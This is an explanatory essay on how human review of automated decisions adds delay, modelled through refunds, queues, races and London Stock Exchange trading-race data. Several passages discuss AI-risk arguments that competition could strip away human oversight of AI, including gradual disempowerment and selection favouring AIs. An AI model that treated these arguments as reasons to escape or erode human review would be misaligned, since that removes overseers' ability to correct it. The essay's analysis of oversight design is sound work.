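# Decision Delay and the Competitive Cost of Human Review

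## What human review is and how it adds delay

Human review requires a person to approve an automated system's proposed action before it takes effect. A bank may want a loan officer to sign off on a loan that software recommends, and an army may want an officer's consent before a weapon fires. Rules on artificial intelligence rely heavily on human oversight of this general kind. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes human review as a premise of current AI governance. It cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which calls for people to oversee high-risk systems, and guidance from the US standards body NIST.

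Review also takes time, which may put those who use it at a disadvantage. Several writers on AI risk argue that a rival who skips review will therefore win, and that competition will push people out of one decision after another. If the disadvantage comes mainly from delay, it should be greatest in the fastest work, such as high-frequency trading (computers buying and selling within fractions of a second), missile defence and the response to cyber attacks, and small in slower work.

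### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses software to handle complaints. The software may pay refunds of up to $100 by itself and must pass anything larger to an employee. A customer writes that a $180 coffee machine arrived cracked, and attaches a photograph. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) propose a general version of such a rule for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. A check on each action returns "allow", "review" or "deny". The refund for the coffee machine would go to review. The times below are invented for illustration.

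| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software recognises a damage claim and finds the order | 2 seconds |
| Proposal | Software checks the photograph and proposes a full refund | 4 seconds |
| Waiting | The case sits until a reviewer is free | 95 minutes |
| Reading | The reviewer opens the claim, the photograph and the order history | 3 minutes |
| Judgement | The reviewer decides that the claim is sound and approves it | 1 minute |
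| Execution | Software sends the payment instruction | 2 seconds |

Decision latency is the time between the arrival of the information a decision needs and the resulting action. Review delay is the part of that time added by human review, including the wait for a free reviewer. The refund would go out in 8 seconds without review, but its decision latency is 99 minutes and 8 seconds because review adds 99 minutes.

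Nearly all of the review delay is time spent waiting for a reviewer who has twenty other cases open or is on a break. Training staff to read and judge twice as fast would save the shop two minutes, while hiring enough people to halve the wait would save more than 47. Hiring can therefore remove much of the delay, but not the four minutes a reviewer needs to look at the photograph and think.

Whether 99 minutes matters depends on the decision window, the time during which an action can still achieve most of its purpose. If the shop has promised an answer within two days, the review uses about 3 per cent of the window and the customer will hardly notice. But if a bank's software suspects that a card being used in a supermarket is stolen, the shopper and the cashier will wait perhaps ten seconds. A careful reviewer who needs four minutes can't decide in that time, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't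 help. The card payment is a latency-bound decision, meaning that its window is shorter than the time an attentive person needs to review it.

The test compares the window with the four minutes of reading and judgement and leaves out the wait. A decision with a one-hour window would miss its deadline at this shop as it is now staffed, but it is not latency-bound, because an idle reviewer could finish it with 56 minutes to spare. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, makes the same comparison by dividing the decision window by the time a competent person needs for review. The ratio is 720 for the refund and about 0.04 for the card payment. Ghanem argues that when the ratio is below one, a person can no longer approve each action, and the choice is between letting the machine act within bounds and not automating the action.

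The denominator of that ratio is less fixed than it looks, because the time review needs depends on how good the review has to be. Ghanem wants reviewers to form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. This takes longer but guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer who sees "refund recommended" and clicks within five seconds has greatly reduced the delay but is no longer reviewing. Evaluating any claim that people can keep up with a machine therefore requires looking at what they do in the time they take.

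### In the loop and on the loop

Human oversight can mean two different arrangements. A person in the loop approves each action, as the shop's reviewer does. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon similarly requires a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. A person on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. Human review refers only to the in-the-loop arrangement.

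Moving the shop's employee from in the loop to on the loop removes the review delay, because refunds go out after eight seconds whether or not anyone is looking. But the employee can no longer refuse a refund before it goes out. Fraudsters might, for example, send the same photograph of a cracked machine with dozens of claims. A reviewer in the loop can refuse the first claim if she spots the fraud. A supervisor on the loop sees a spike on a screen, perhaps ten minutes and thirty payments later, and halts the rest. The shop loses those thirty payments unless it can claw them back, which is why Ghanem would allow on-the-loop control mainly for actions that someone can undo, inside limits that a named person has set beforehand.

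Ghanem thinks that most disputes about human oversight arise because the speakers have different arrangements in mind. That seems right, and it makes some apparent disagreements smaller. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of claims about imminent superintelligence, say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that approval of every action is only one model of oversight, "and an extreme one". They expect people to stay in control of AI systems without approving everything.

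### The argument that competition removes review

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known recent statement of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall well behind firms that hand substantial control to AI, and possibly become uncompetitive. They expect the same pressure on states that rely on people for defence or administration. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Selection operates wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that companies and their AI systems meet all three conditions, so the arrangements that compete best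 will spread, whatever anyone intended.

Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

1. Human review takes time.
2. That time costs the reviewing party something.
3. A rival who drops review therefore gains.
4. The others must drop review too, or lose their place.

Human review takes time, and that delay matters more as software improves. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay which argues that systems acting on their own will displace systems that only advise, shows this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the latency, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. In the essay's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's latency, so better software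 can at most double its speed. In the refund case, *h* is about 0.999. Perfect software would make the refund about a tenth of one per cent faster, while removing the reviewer would make it some 740 times faster.

Amdahl's law measures how long a process takes, so these ratios don't show how much money a delay loses. Delay loses money only if a later result is worth less. A later refund is worth hardly any less, especially if the customer's bank then takes three days to post the payment. A later loan decision may be worth less, because the applicant can accept another lender's offer in the meantime. The latency penalty is the value lost to a rival, an adversary or the passage of time because of review delay. A 740-fold speed-up is worth nothing unless delay causes such a penalty, which can happen in four ways: the chance expires, a rival gets there first, the value shrinks gradually, or work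 piles up in front of the reviewer.

A latency penalty alone doesn't show that a rival gains by dropping review, because the rival also bears the losses a reviewer would have prevented. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour, takes four minutes per refund, and stops two bad refunds of $180 in every hundred. Reviewing a hundred refunds costs $200 and saves $360, so dropping review makes sense only if delay costs the shop more than $1.60 per refund. If the software improves until only one refund in a hundred is bad, review still costs $200 but saves only $180, and the shop does better without it even if delay costs nothing.

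Hendrycks describes this second route. In his story, which he labels hypothetical, people check the machine's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction the firm removes the checks "in the name of efficiency". He says that AI systems will take over work because they are cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labour. He discusses speed later, in general terms, saying that microprocessors run a million or more times faster than neurons, so a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for each second of human thought. This comparison concerns how fast a machine could think and does not show that a refund, a hiring decision or a supply contract is worth more for coming sooner.

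Kulveit and colleagues give speed and other advantages of AI more equal weight. They predict "better and faster decisions" about investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources. Some of their reasons for expecting firms to use AI are unrelated to delay. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The system works around the clock, and payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules for employees do not apply to it. They also say that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, that financial markets might move too quickly for human participants, and that states might come to treat human input as a source of error or delay.

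If a human reviewer earned a normal wage but answered instantly, nearly all of Hendrycks's case for dropping her would still hold, as would most of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because she would still cost money and might judge worse than the machine. The Amdahl argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* would no longer apply, but the paper's arguments from cost and error would. Its example of error is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. As the programs improved, the human partners stopped contributing useful moves and began adding mistakes. All three works argue from incentives, and none estimates how much of the pressure on human review comes from delay. They make a plausible case that competition creates this pressure, but a much weaker case that it does so because review is slow.

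The claim that others must follow is the most disputed part of the argument. It holds only if rivals compete for the same customers or territory, the gain is large enough to move them, and no law, liability or customer preference cancels that gain. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that races to the bottom on safety have been very common, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, but argues that they ended once regulators made companies bear the cost of their own accidents. On this view, AI races and their remedies will be specific to sectors. The essay also cites self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. This example concerns safety practice in general and is only loosely related to the approval of individual actions, but it shows that cutting a safeguard can hurt a company.

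*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection: gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters in the refund example. When the software makes two bad refunds in a hundred, the reviewer saves the shop more than her wage. If the software stopped improving at that point, the shop would lose money by dismissing her unless delay were expensive.

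### Two answers about how far the penalty reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness is a disadvantage in only a few fields, because most work does not require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. In the exceptions, such as nuclear reactor control, engineers build narrow tools to do the fast part while people keep control of the overall system. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis leaves out military AI, which includes some of the hardest cases.

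On the broad view, the delay penalty affects most competitive work. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to "any sort of process". Pressure could spread from fast work to slow work in two ways, neither of which requires a short decision window at the start. One is tempo contagion, in which one party has less time to decide because a rival has become faster. For example, a two-day refund is generous only until another shop pays in a minute. The other is volume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents produce more than people can examine, and *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

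The two answers are closer on per-action review than their tone suggests. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that approval of every action usually "devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. Someone can therefore believe that speed rarely matters and still expect per-action review to disappear from most work because of its cost and tedium. A finding that few decisions are latency-bound would count against the broad answer about delay, but it would not show that human review will last.

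How to keep people in control depends on whether the competitive penalty for human review is narrow or broad. If it is narrow, a government can require a person's approval for loans, hiring or medical treatment with little harm to competitiveness, and a single firm can keep reviewers without waiting for its rivals. The few fast domains then need other controls, such as limits set in advance and audits afterwards. If the penalty is broad, a firm or country that keeps review alone is at a constant disadvantage, and a rule holds only if it binds all the serious competitors, including foreign ones. The cause of the penalty matters as much as its reach. More reviewers on shift will shorten a delay but won't help a firm whose problem is the wage bill. Liability for bad refunds changes that firm's costs, but it can't give a bank more than ten seconds to check a payment at the till.

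Even if only a few domains are fast, that is only partly reassuring, because mistakes in those domains can do great harm. A shop that pays a bad refund loses $180, but an air-defence crew that fires on a false alarm may kill a planeload of passengers, and that crew is among those with the least time to check.

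## Models of how delay turns into loss

Deadlines, gradual decay, races and queues each have a simple model, and the same ten-minute review can cause no loss under one model and total loss under another.

Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, give a general definition of the loss from delay, which they developed for emergency medicine. The expected cost of delayed action is the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later, averaged over the possible problems. In their example, an unconscious motorcyclist most probably has a severe permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference. But there is a one-in-ten chance of bleeding inside the skull, which would need immediate treatment at a trauma centre. Nearly all the expected loss comes from this less likely diagnosis. The loss also depends on what happens during the delay.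 A patient with a haemorrhage keeps bleeding, while a customer waiting for a refund is only mildly annoyed.

### Deadlines

Let *W* be the decision window, *a* the time the software needs and *d* the review delay. The action keeps its full value if *a* + *d* is no more than *W*, and is worth nothing otherwise. Suppose a shop's software detects at 11 o'clock that a supplier's $400 discount ends at noon. A 50-minute review costs the shop nothing, but a 70-minute review costs it $400. Cutting the delay from three hours to two would save nothing, because the approval would still come after noon.

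Often nobody knows when the deadline will fall. Horvitz and Seiver give each possible deadline a probability. A shopper at a till may give up after ten seconds or after a minute, so each extra second of checking loses a few more sales. If the chance of losing her in the next second stays the same no matter how long she has waited, the expected value of the sale halves at regular intervals. Gradual decay can therefore be the average effect of many separate deadlines.

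### Gradual decay

The usual formula for decay is *V*(*t*) = *V*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *V*₀ is the value of acting at once, *t* is the delay and *T* is the half-life, the time in which the value halves. A delay of one half-life reduces the value by half, and a delay of two reduces it by three quarters. For short delays the fraction lost is roughly 0.7 × *t*/*T*, so a delay of one hundredth of a half-life reduces the value by about 0.7 per cent.

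The loss depends as much on the opportunity's half-life as on the delay. In the refund example, the 99 minutes of review would reduce an opportunity's value by about 5 per cent if its half-life were a day, and by 68 per cent if its half-life were an hour.

Real values may not halve so regularly. A sales enquiry, for example, may lose most of its value in the first hour and little afterwards. Horvitz and Seiver asked trauma experts to estimate how survival changes with delay for each class of injury, instead of assuming one formula for all. Without such estimates, the halving rule is a reasonable first guess, but a firm that relies on it should check it against its own records.

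### Races

In a race, the first firm to act wins the whole prize. If a firm would act after *a* minutes and its rival after *b*, the firm still wins if review adds less than *b* − *a* minutes, and loses the whole prize if review adds more. Suppose two lenders are answering an applicant who will take the first offer. One needs 20 minutes and the other 50. The faster lender can add 25 minutes of review and still win the customer, but would lose the customer by adding 35. If both lenders add 35 minutes, the faster one still wins, because the outcome depends only on the gap between them.

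That result holds only if the prize keeps its value during the delay. If the applicant's house purchase falls through at noon, both lenders can lose the business even though their delays are equal. The applicant waits longer in any case, which may not matter to the lenders.

The time at which the rival acts works like a deadline that the rival can move, which is how tempo contagion starts. The gaps are smallest between traders whose computers compete for the same out-of-date price on an exchange, where a tiny fraction of a second decides who gets it.

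### Queues

Queues differ from the other three because they produce the delay. Suppose cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and the time she needs for each varies randomly. If, on average, she can finish *μ* cases an hour and *λ* arrive, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours. For a reviewer who needs five minutes per case, *μ* is 12.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of her time in use | Mean time to a decision |
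|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

The work grows by 19 per cent from the top row to the bottom row and the delay grows twentyfold, although each case still takes the reviewer five minutes. She can't use a quiet spell to work on cases that haven't arrived, and when she has little time to spare, the backlog from one busy spell lasts into the next. At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the backlog grows without limit. The 10-hour delay is a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity would take months of continuous work to reach it. A reviewer who starts each morning with an empty desk will see shorter delays.

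The average wait also doesn't show how many cases miss a deadline. In this model the share of cases that take longer than *W* hours is *e*^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*W*). With a one-hour window, 14 per cent of cases miss it at 10 arrivals an hour, 37 per cent at 11 and 90 per cent at 11.9. A queue can therefore keep up with arrivals even when most of its decisions come too late. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, deals with this by requiring every rule that passes a decision to a person to state how long the action stays reversible. If the expected wait is longer than that, the system refuses the action by default.

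Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who check AI drafts. The average wait before a reviewer starts on a case is the product of three factors:

- congestion, *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time in use
- variability, (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c*² is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its mean
- the average handling time.

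The simple model has *c*² = 1, which gives a wait of 25 minutes at 10 arrivals an hour. If every case took exactly five minutes, *c*² would be zero and the wait would halve.

Variability matters here because errors that slip past a reviewer come back as repair work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes a person an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes her half an hour, but 15 per cent of drafts come back for about 2 hours 20 minutes of repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but tasks wait longer with AI when fewer than about 0.76 arrive per hour. At one task every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it gives about 3 hours with AI and 5 without, because close to capacity the lower average matters more than the extra variability. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers for illustration and did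 not measure a real team.

In their model, hurrying a reviewer can make the queue longer. If she cut each check from 30 minutes to 20 and the share of drafts that came back rose from 15 to 25 per cent, each task would take 55 minutes of human time instead of 51.

### When review pays

Horvitz and Seiver's formula holds the evidence fixed during the delay, so waiting can only lose value. A reviewer uses the time to find errors, which gives review a benefit to set against the loss. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats the same trade-off for a computer that can act now or go on calculating towards a better decision while the value of acting falls. For human review the rule is:

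**errors caught × cost of an error > reviewer cost + delay cost**

Without the delay cost, this is an old rule from factory inspection. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defects exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and should inspect none otherwise.

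Suppose software makes an error in 2 per cent of decisions, each error costs $5,000, and a reviewer who costs $10 per decision catches 60 per cent of the errors. Review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 per decision, or $50 after paying the reviewer. On an opportunity worth $1,000, review therefore breaks even when the delay reduces the value by 5 per cent, which takes about 0.074 half-lives under the decay formula.

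| Half-life of the opportunity | Longest review delay that still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 12 hours 26 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 1 hour | 4 minutes 26 seconds |
| 1 minute | 4.4 seconds |

The same reviewer, at the same wage, is a good investment in the top rows and useless in the bottom one. The result also depends on the software's error rate. If that fell from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, review would save only $15, and the longest worthwhile delay for a half-life of a day would fall from 107 minutes to about 10. As with the refunds, review loses money even without delay once the software is good enough, here at an error rate below 0.33 per cent.

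The example leaves several things out:

- **Wrong refusals.** If the reviewer also blocks 1 per cent of good decisions, that costs about $10 each time she reviews, and the 107 minutes shrink to about 85.
- **Errors that hurt other people.** A firm counts only the costs it bears, so it may drop a review that is worth keeping for its customers.
- **Hurry.** The 60 per cent is fixed here, but a reviewer under time pressure will probably catch less.
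- **Rare disasters.** The rule works with averages. A firm that a single error could bankrupt should accept more delay than the rule allows.
- **Doing nothing.** The rule compares review with acting unreviewed. If an error cost more than $50,000, unreviewed action would lose more than the $1,000 it could gain, and the firm would do better to let the opportunity go. Refusal by default, as in *SARC*, makes sense for such decisions.

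The rule also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, which matters in a race. Suppose two equally fast firms with this software compete for the same $1,000 opportunities, and a firm that reviews always loses to one that doesn't. Each firm pays its reviewer whether it wins or not. The table gives one firm's average profit per opportunity.

| | Rival reviews | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews** | $470 | −$10 |
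| **Firm drops review** | $900 | $450 |

Each firm earns more without review, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and earn $450 each, although they would earn $470 each if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A rule requiring both firms to keep review would solve it, at least until they began to compete on how fast their reviewers work.

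In this example each firm loses only $20 by giving up review, but a firm that kept review while its rival dropped it would lose $460. The pressure to drop review in a race can therefore be far greater than the harm review does when everyone uses it. The other three mechanisms lack this feature, because a firm with a deadline, a decaying opportunity or a long queue gains nothing from its rival's delay unless it is also in a race.

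### What more or faster reviewers can cure

Losses caused by queues are the easiest to reduce. At 11.9 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer would cut the mean time to a decision from 10 hours to under 7 minutes, and a single reviewer who worked 10 per cent faster would cut it to 46 minutes. A small increase in capacity shortens delays greatly when a team is nearly full, but only slightly when it has ample spare capacity.

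With gradual decay, adding reviewers reduces the loss until only the reading time is left. For the refund, that would cut the delay from 99 minutes to four. In the worked example, review with a four-minute delay is worthwhile if the half-life is longer than about 54 minutes, while review with a 99-minute delay is worthwhile only if it is longer than about 22 hours. Between those two half-lives, whether review is worthwhile depends on how many reviewers the firm employs. Below about 54 minutes, it isn't worthwhile at any staffing level.

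Hiring more reviewers can't help with latency-bound decisions or in a race against a machine. If a rival's software acts in a tenth of a second, cutting a four-minute review to two minutes still leaves the rival with the whole prize. Faster review helps against a rival that also uses human reviewers, but that rival can hire more of them too.

Doing review alongside other work can remove the delay it causes, even if the reviewer reads no faster. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, point out that the mean delays of steps in sequence add up, whereas steps that run side by side take only as long as the slowest. They model chains of AI programs, but the same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer. If a warehouse needs ten minutes to pack an order, a reviewer can spend four of those minutes checking it without delaying the order.

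A temporary measure can also lengthen the window. Horvitz and Seiver consider whether paramedics should treat a patient at the roadside or drive off at once. Roadside treatment takes time but slows the damage, so it is worthwhile if it gains more time than it takes. Similarly, a bank's software can freeze a suspicious transfer for an hour so that an employee can look at it. Nobody reviews the freeze before it happens, so this works only where a mistaken freeze does little harm.

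### Reviewing only some cases

Many organisations review only the cases that look risky, so some cases finish quickly and others take longer. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a US consumer lender's system for checking the identity of credit applicants. Under the old process, which mixed fixed rules with manual work, the median case took two to three days. After the lender brought in AI agents, about four in five cases finished the same day without a reviewer, and people handled the rest within a week. This is a before-and-after account by people who worked on the system, so other changes may explain part of the gain.

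Guda and colleagues write the average time as *L* + (1 − *p*) × *W*, where *L* is the automated time, *p* the share of cases that need no reviewer and *W* the time that human review takes. If every referred case took a full week, the average would be 1.4 days plus the automated time. Hardly any applicant's wait is close to that average, because most get an answer the same day and some of the others may wait longer than under the old process.

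The formula treats *W* as a constant, so it leaves out the queue, as Guda and colleagues acknowledge. They say the automated path can grow without more review staff, but if one case in five still needs human review, the reviewers' workload grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

Selective review can also shorten the queue. Suppose the reviewer who handles 12 cases an hour receives only 2 of every 10 that arrive. The mean time to a decision on the cases she reviews falls from 30 minutes to 6. But the cases that software sends to a reviewer are usually the hard ones. If they take her 15 minutes each instead of 5, their mean time goes back up to 30 minutes, although the other eight cases no longer wait.

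Selective review misses errors in the cases that nobody checks. In the worked example, 100 decisions contain two errors on average. Full review catches 1.2 of them, saving $6,000 for $1,000 in reviewer time. If the riskiest fifth of cases contains 70 per cent of the errors, selective review catches 0.84, saving $4,200 for $200. Before any delay cost, full review is $1,000 better, or $12.50 for each of the 80 cases that selective review would skip. With a half-life of a day, delay costs more than $12.50 per case after about 26 minutes, and selective review becomes the better choice. If the software were worse at spotting its own errors, full review would remain the better choice at longer delays.

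Whether a person checks a case should depend on how risky it looks and how busy the reviewers are. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) compare the expected cost of an unreviewed error with the reviewer's fee plus the delay that one more case imposes on the cases behind it. The best policy sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows and more as the software becomes less reliable. They find that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely.

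Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result for reviewers who glance at each draft and then decide how closely to look. The reviewer should check a draft only if the chance of an error exceeds *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the cost of the reviewer's time to everyone waiting, *κ* measures how quickly checking finds errors and *K* is the cost of a missed error. In their illustration, a shift towards riskier drafts lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent, so drafts with a one-in-four chance of error pass unchecked. This may be the best use of a tired team's hours, but it means that scrutiny falls when errors become more common. Both results are theoretical, and neither pair of researchers tested whether real reviewers behave this way.

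Selective review also depends on the software identifying risky cases, so errors that look routine go through. In the lender's system, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a person had to sign off on the new policy before it took effect. Until then, the agent kept running the check on customers who no longer needed it. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Case-by-case routing did not catch this error, which the review delay had caused.

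Fraudsters who learn that claims under a certain size or risk score get no human check can keep their claims just below that threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest partly random inspection for such settings, so that even a harmless-looking claim has some chance of reaching a person.

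## Exchange records of races between trading machines

Trading on stock exchanges is close to a pure race. The London Stock Exchange's internal records from 2015 show who lost each race and by how many millionths of a second. The racers were computers, so the records contain no direct test of human review, but they show how short a delay can lose a trader the race and how much money winning is worth.

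### How an out-of-date price becomes a race

An exchange's computer keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, known as quotes. Firms that post both kinds earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, and have to change their quotes when the market moves. Latency arbitrage means trading against a quote before its owner has changed it. Suppose firm A offers to sell 100 shares of an S&P 500 index fund in New York at $500.01 each.

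1. A large purchase in Chicago pushes up the price of futures, which are contracts on the same index. The fund's shares are now worth $500.10.
2. Firm A's software sends a message to cancel its out-of-date offer.
3. The software of firms B, C, D and E has seen the same price change and sends orders to buy at $500.01.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If B's comes first, B gains $9 and A loses $9. The other three learn that nothing is left, and A learns that it was too late to cancel.

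Traders call this "sniping". *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) shows that if *N* firms are equally fast, the one that posted the quote fails to cancel it in time with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. Here A would cancel in time only one time in five, although all the firms had the same information.

### Why more speed leaves the prize intact

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute the race for speed to the rules of the exchange. One trader is always first, even when everyone learns the news at the same time, because the exchange treats time as continuous and processes messages one by one.

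To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose out-of-date quotes are worth $100 an hour to whoever takes them, and five equally fast firms compete. One firm posts the quotes, and each of the four snipers wins a fifth of the races, or $20 an hour. The posting firm loses $80 an hour to them and will keep posting only if it also ends up with $20, so ordinary investors must pay it the full $100 through the spread. New firms will enter until the cost of fast equipment uses up each firm's share. Speed doesn't enter the calculation, so if all five firms halve their reaction times, they still divide $100 an hour between them.

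According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the median opportunity in the Chicago–New York trade lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011, while its profitability stayed the same. Budish and his co-authors concluded that the arms race "just continually raises the bar for how fast one has to be". In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish says it was soon obsolete.

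Crypto exchanges are a partial exception. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) looks at arbitrage trades made in two quick steps. On Binance, a large exchange, the gap between the steps fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10 for most of the volume of one common type, while the profit per trade also fell. The reward for winning a race can evidently shrink, at least per trade, but the speed needed to compete still rose.

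*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of trading research, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm pays for speed because each must do so to avoid being sniped. The two firms that dropped review faced the same dilemma.

### The London records

Most research on trading uses an exchange's public record, which leaves out failed orders and so does not show who lost a race, or even that there was one. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which the UK's financial regulator had demanded under its legal powers. The data consist of about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest listed UK companies on 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015. A single clock timestamped every message as it reached the outer edge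 of the exchange's network, after which a trader cannot speed it up.

The researchers count a race when four conditions hold:

- Two or more participants act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one tries to take a quote, and the others try to take or cancel it.
- At least one succeeds and at least one fails.
- They all act at "the same time".

The last condition is hard to apply because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. The researchers therefore checked whether the second message could be a reply to the first. The exchange typically needed about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and report the outcome, and the fastest trader then needed at least 29 more to respond. If the second message arrived sooner than that, its sender must have been reacting to some earlier event. The cut-off averaged about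 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been only one or two races a day, so very few of them can be accidents. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5–10 microseconds. The median margin was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange.

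The races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day, and about 22 per cent of the day's trading by value took place in them. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and also accounted for over 80 per cent of the losses. Four of the six mainly traded against quotes that others had posted. Participants outside the top six took only about 20 per cent of the volume traded in races but had posted the quotes for 58 per cent of it.

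A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is at least 20,000 times the most common winning margin and leaves no time for reading the order. A reviewer who approved each order after a one-second glance would add a delay of more than 12,000 times the mean margin. People were too slow long before 2015. In 2005 the median opportunity between Chicago and New York lasted only about half a human reaction time, so a person could not have approved each order even before firms bought the speed they have added since.

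### What the prize is worth

The average race was worth about £2, or a little over half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move). In around a fifth of races, the winner had a loss one second later. Dividing all race profits by the value of all trading gives 0.42 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1 per cent), or £4.20 on every £100,000 traded. Dividing them by the value of trading outside races gives 0.53 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues estimate race profits of about £60 million a year for the UK and, by applying the London ratio to other countries' trading volumes, $4.8 billion for the world's stock markets in 2018.

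These estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3,000 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races a day per FTSE 100 share | 297 | 537 | 800 |
| Share of trading value in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Profits as a share of all trading, in basis points | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| World total for 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

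The middle column is a reasonable guess, but firms with slightly slower equipment may well be racing too, which favours the higher figures. Every plausible window is far too short for a person to react, since even 3,000 microseconds is less than a fiftieth of a human reaction time.

The world total is much less secure than the London figures. It rests on the assumption that nine weeks on one exchange are typical of markets with quite different structures, and it covers only shares. Budish's 2023 slides put the yearly stakes in the tens of billions of dollars and list futures, bonds, currencies and commodities among the assets that firms race to trade. Budish co-wrote the theory, the proposed remedy and the London study, so an independent replication would be very valuable.

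Newer work has struggled to measure races directly because failed orders are so hard to obtain. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders arriving within microseconds of each other at CME, the Chicago futures exchange. It treats races as the leading explanation but can't confirm them from the public feed. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) puts the decision time of fast trading systems at a few microseconds, and points out that public feeds understate competition because they show only the winners. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses public quotes to count opportunities for latency arbitrage. It counts one whenever the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices jumps more than a cent past the previous best quote. This method can show how often a race could have happened, but not who took part or what they won. The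 2026 review of trading research still relied on the London study for the size of the race.

### Who pays for being slow

Races between trading machines are among the clearest cases of latency-bound decisions. A firm that had a person review every order would win no races. If it also posted quotes, it would lose nearly every race over its own outdated quotes.

But this penalty for slowness falls only on firms that post quotes or snipe them, a smaller group than the share of trading in races might suggest. A pension fund that buys shares to hold for ten years pays a slightly wider spread because of the snipers, around £50 on a £1 million purchase, but it pays the same whether its investment committee took an hour or a month to approve the purchase. The review delay may also cost the fund money if the price moves in the meantime, but the London records don't measure that loss.

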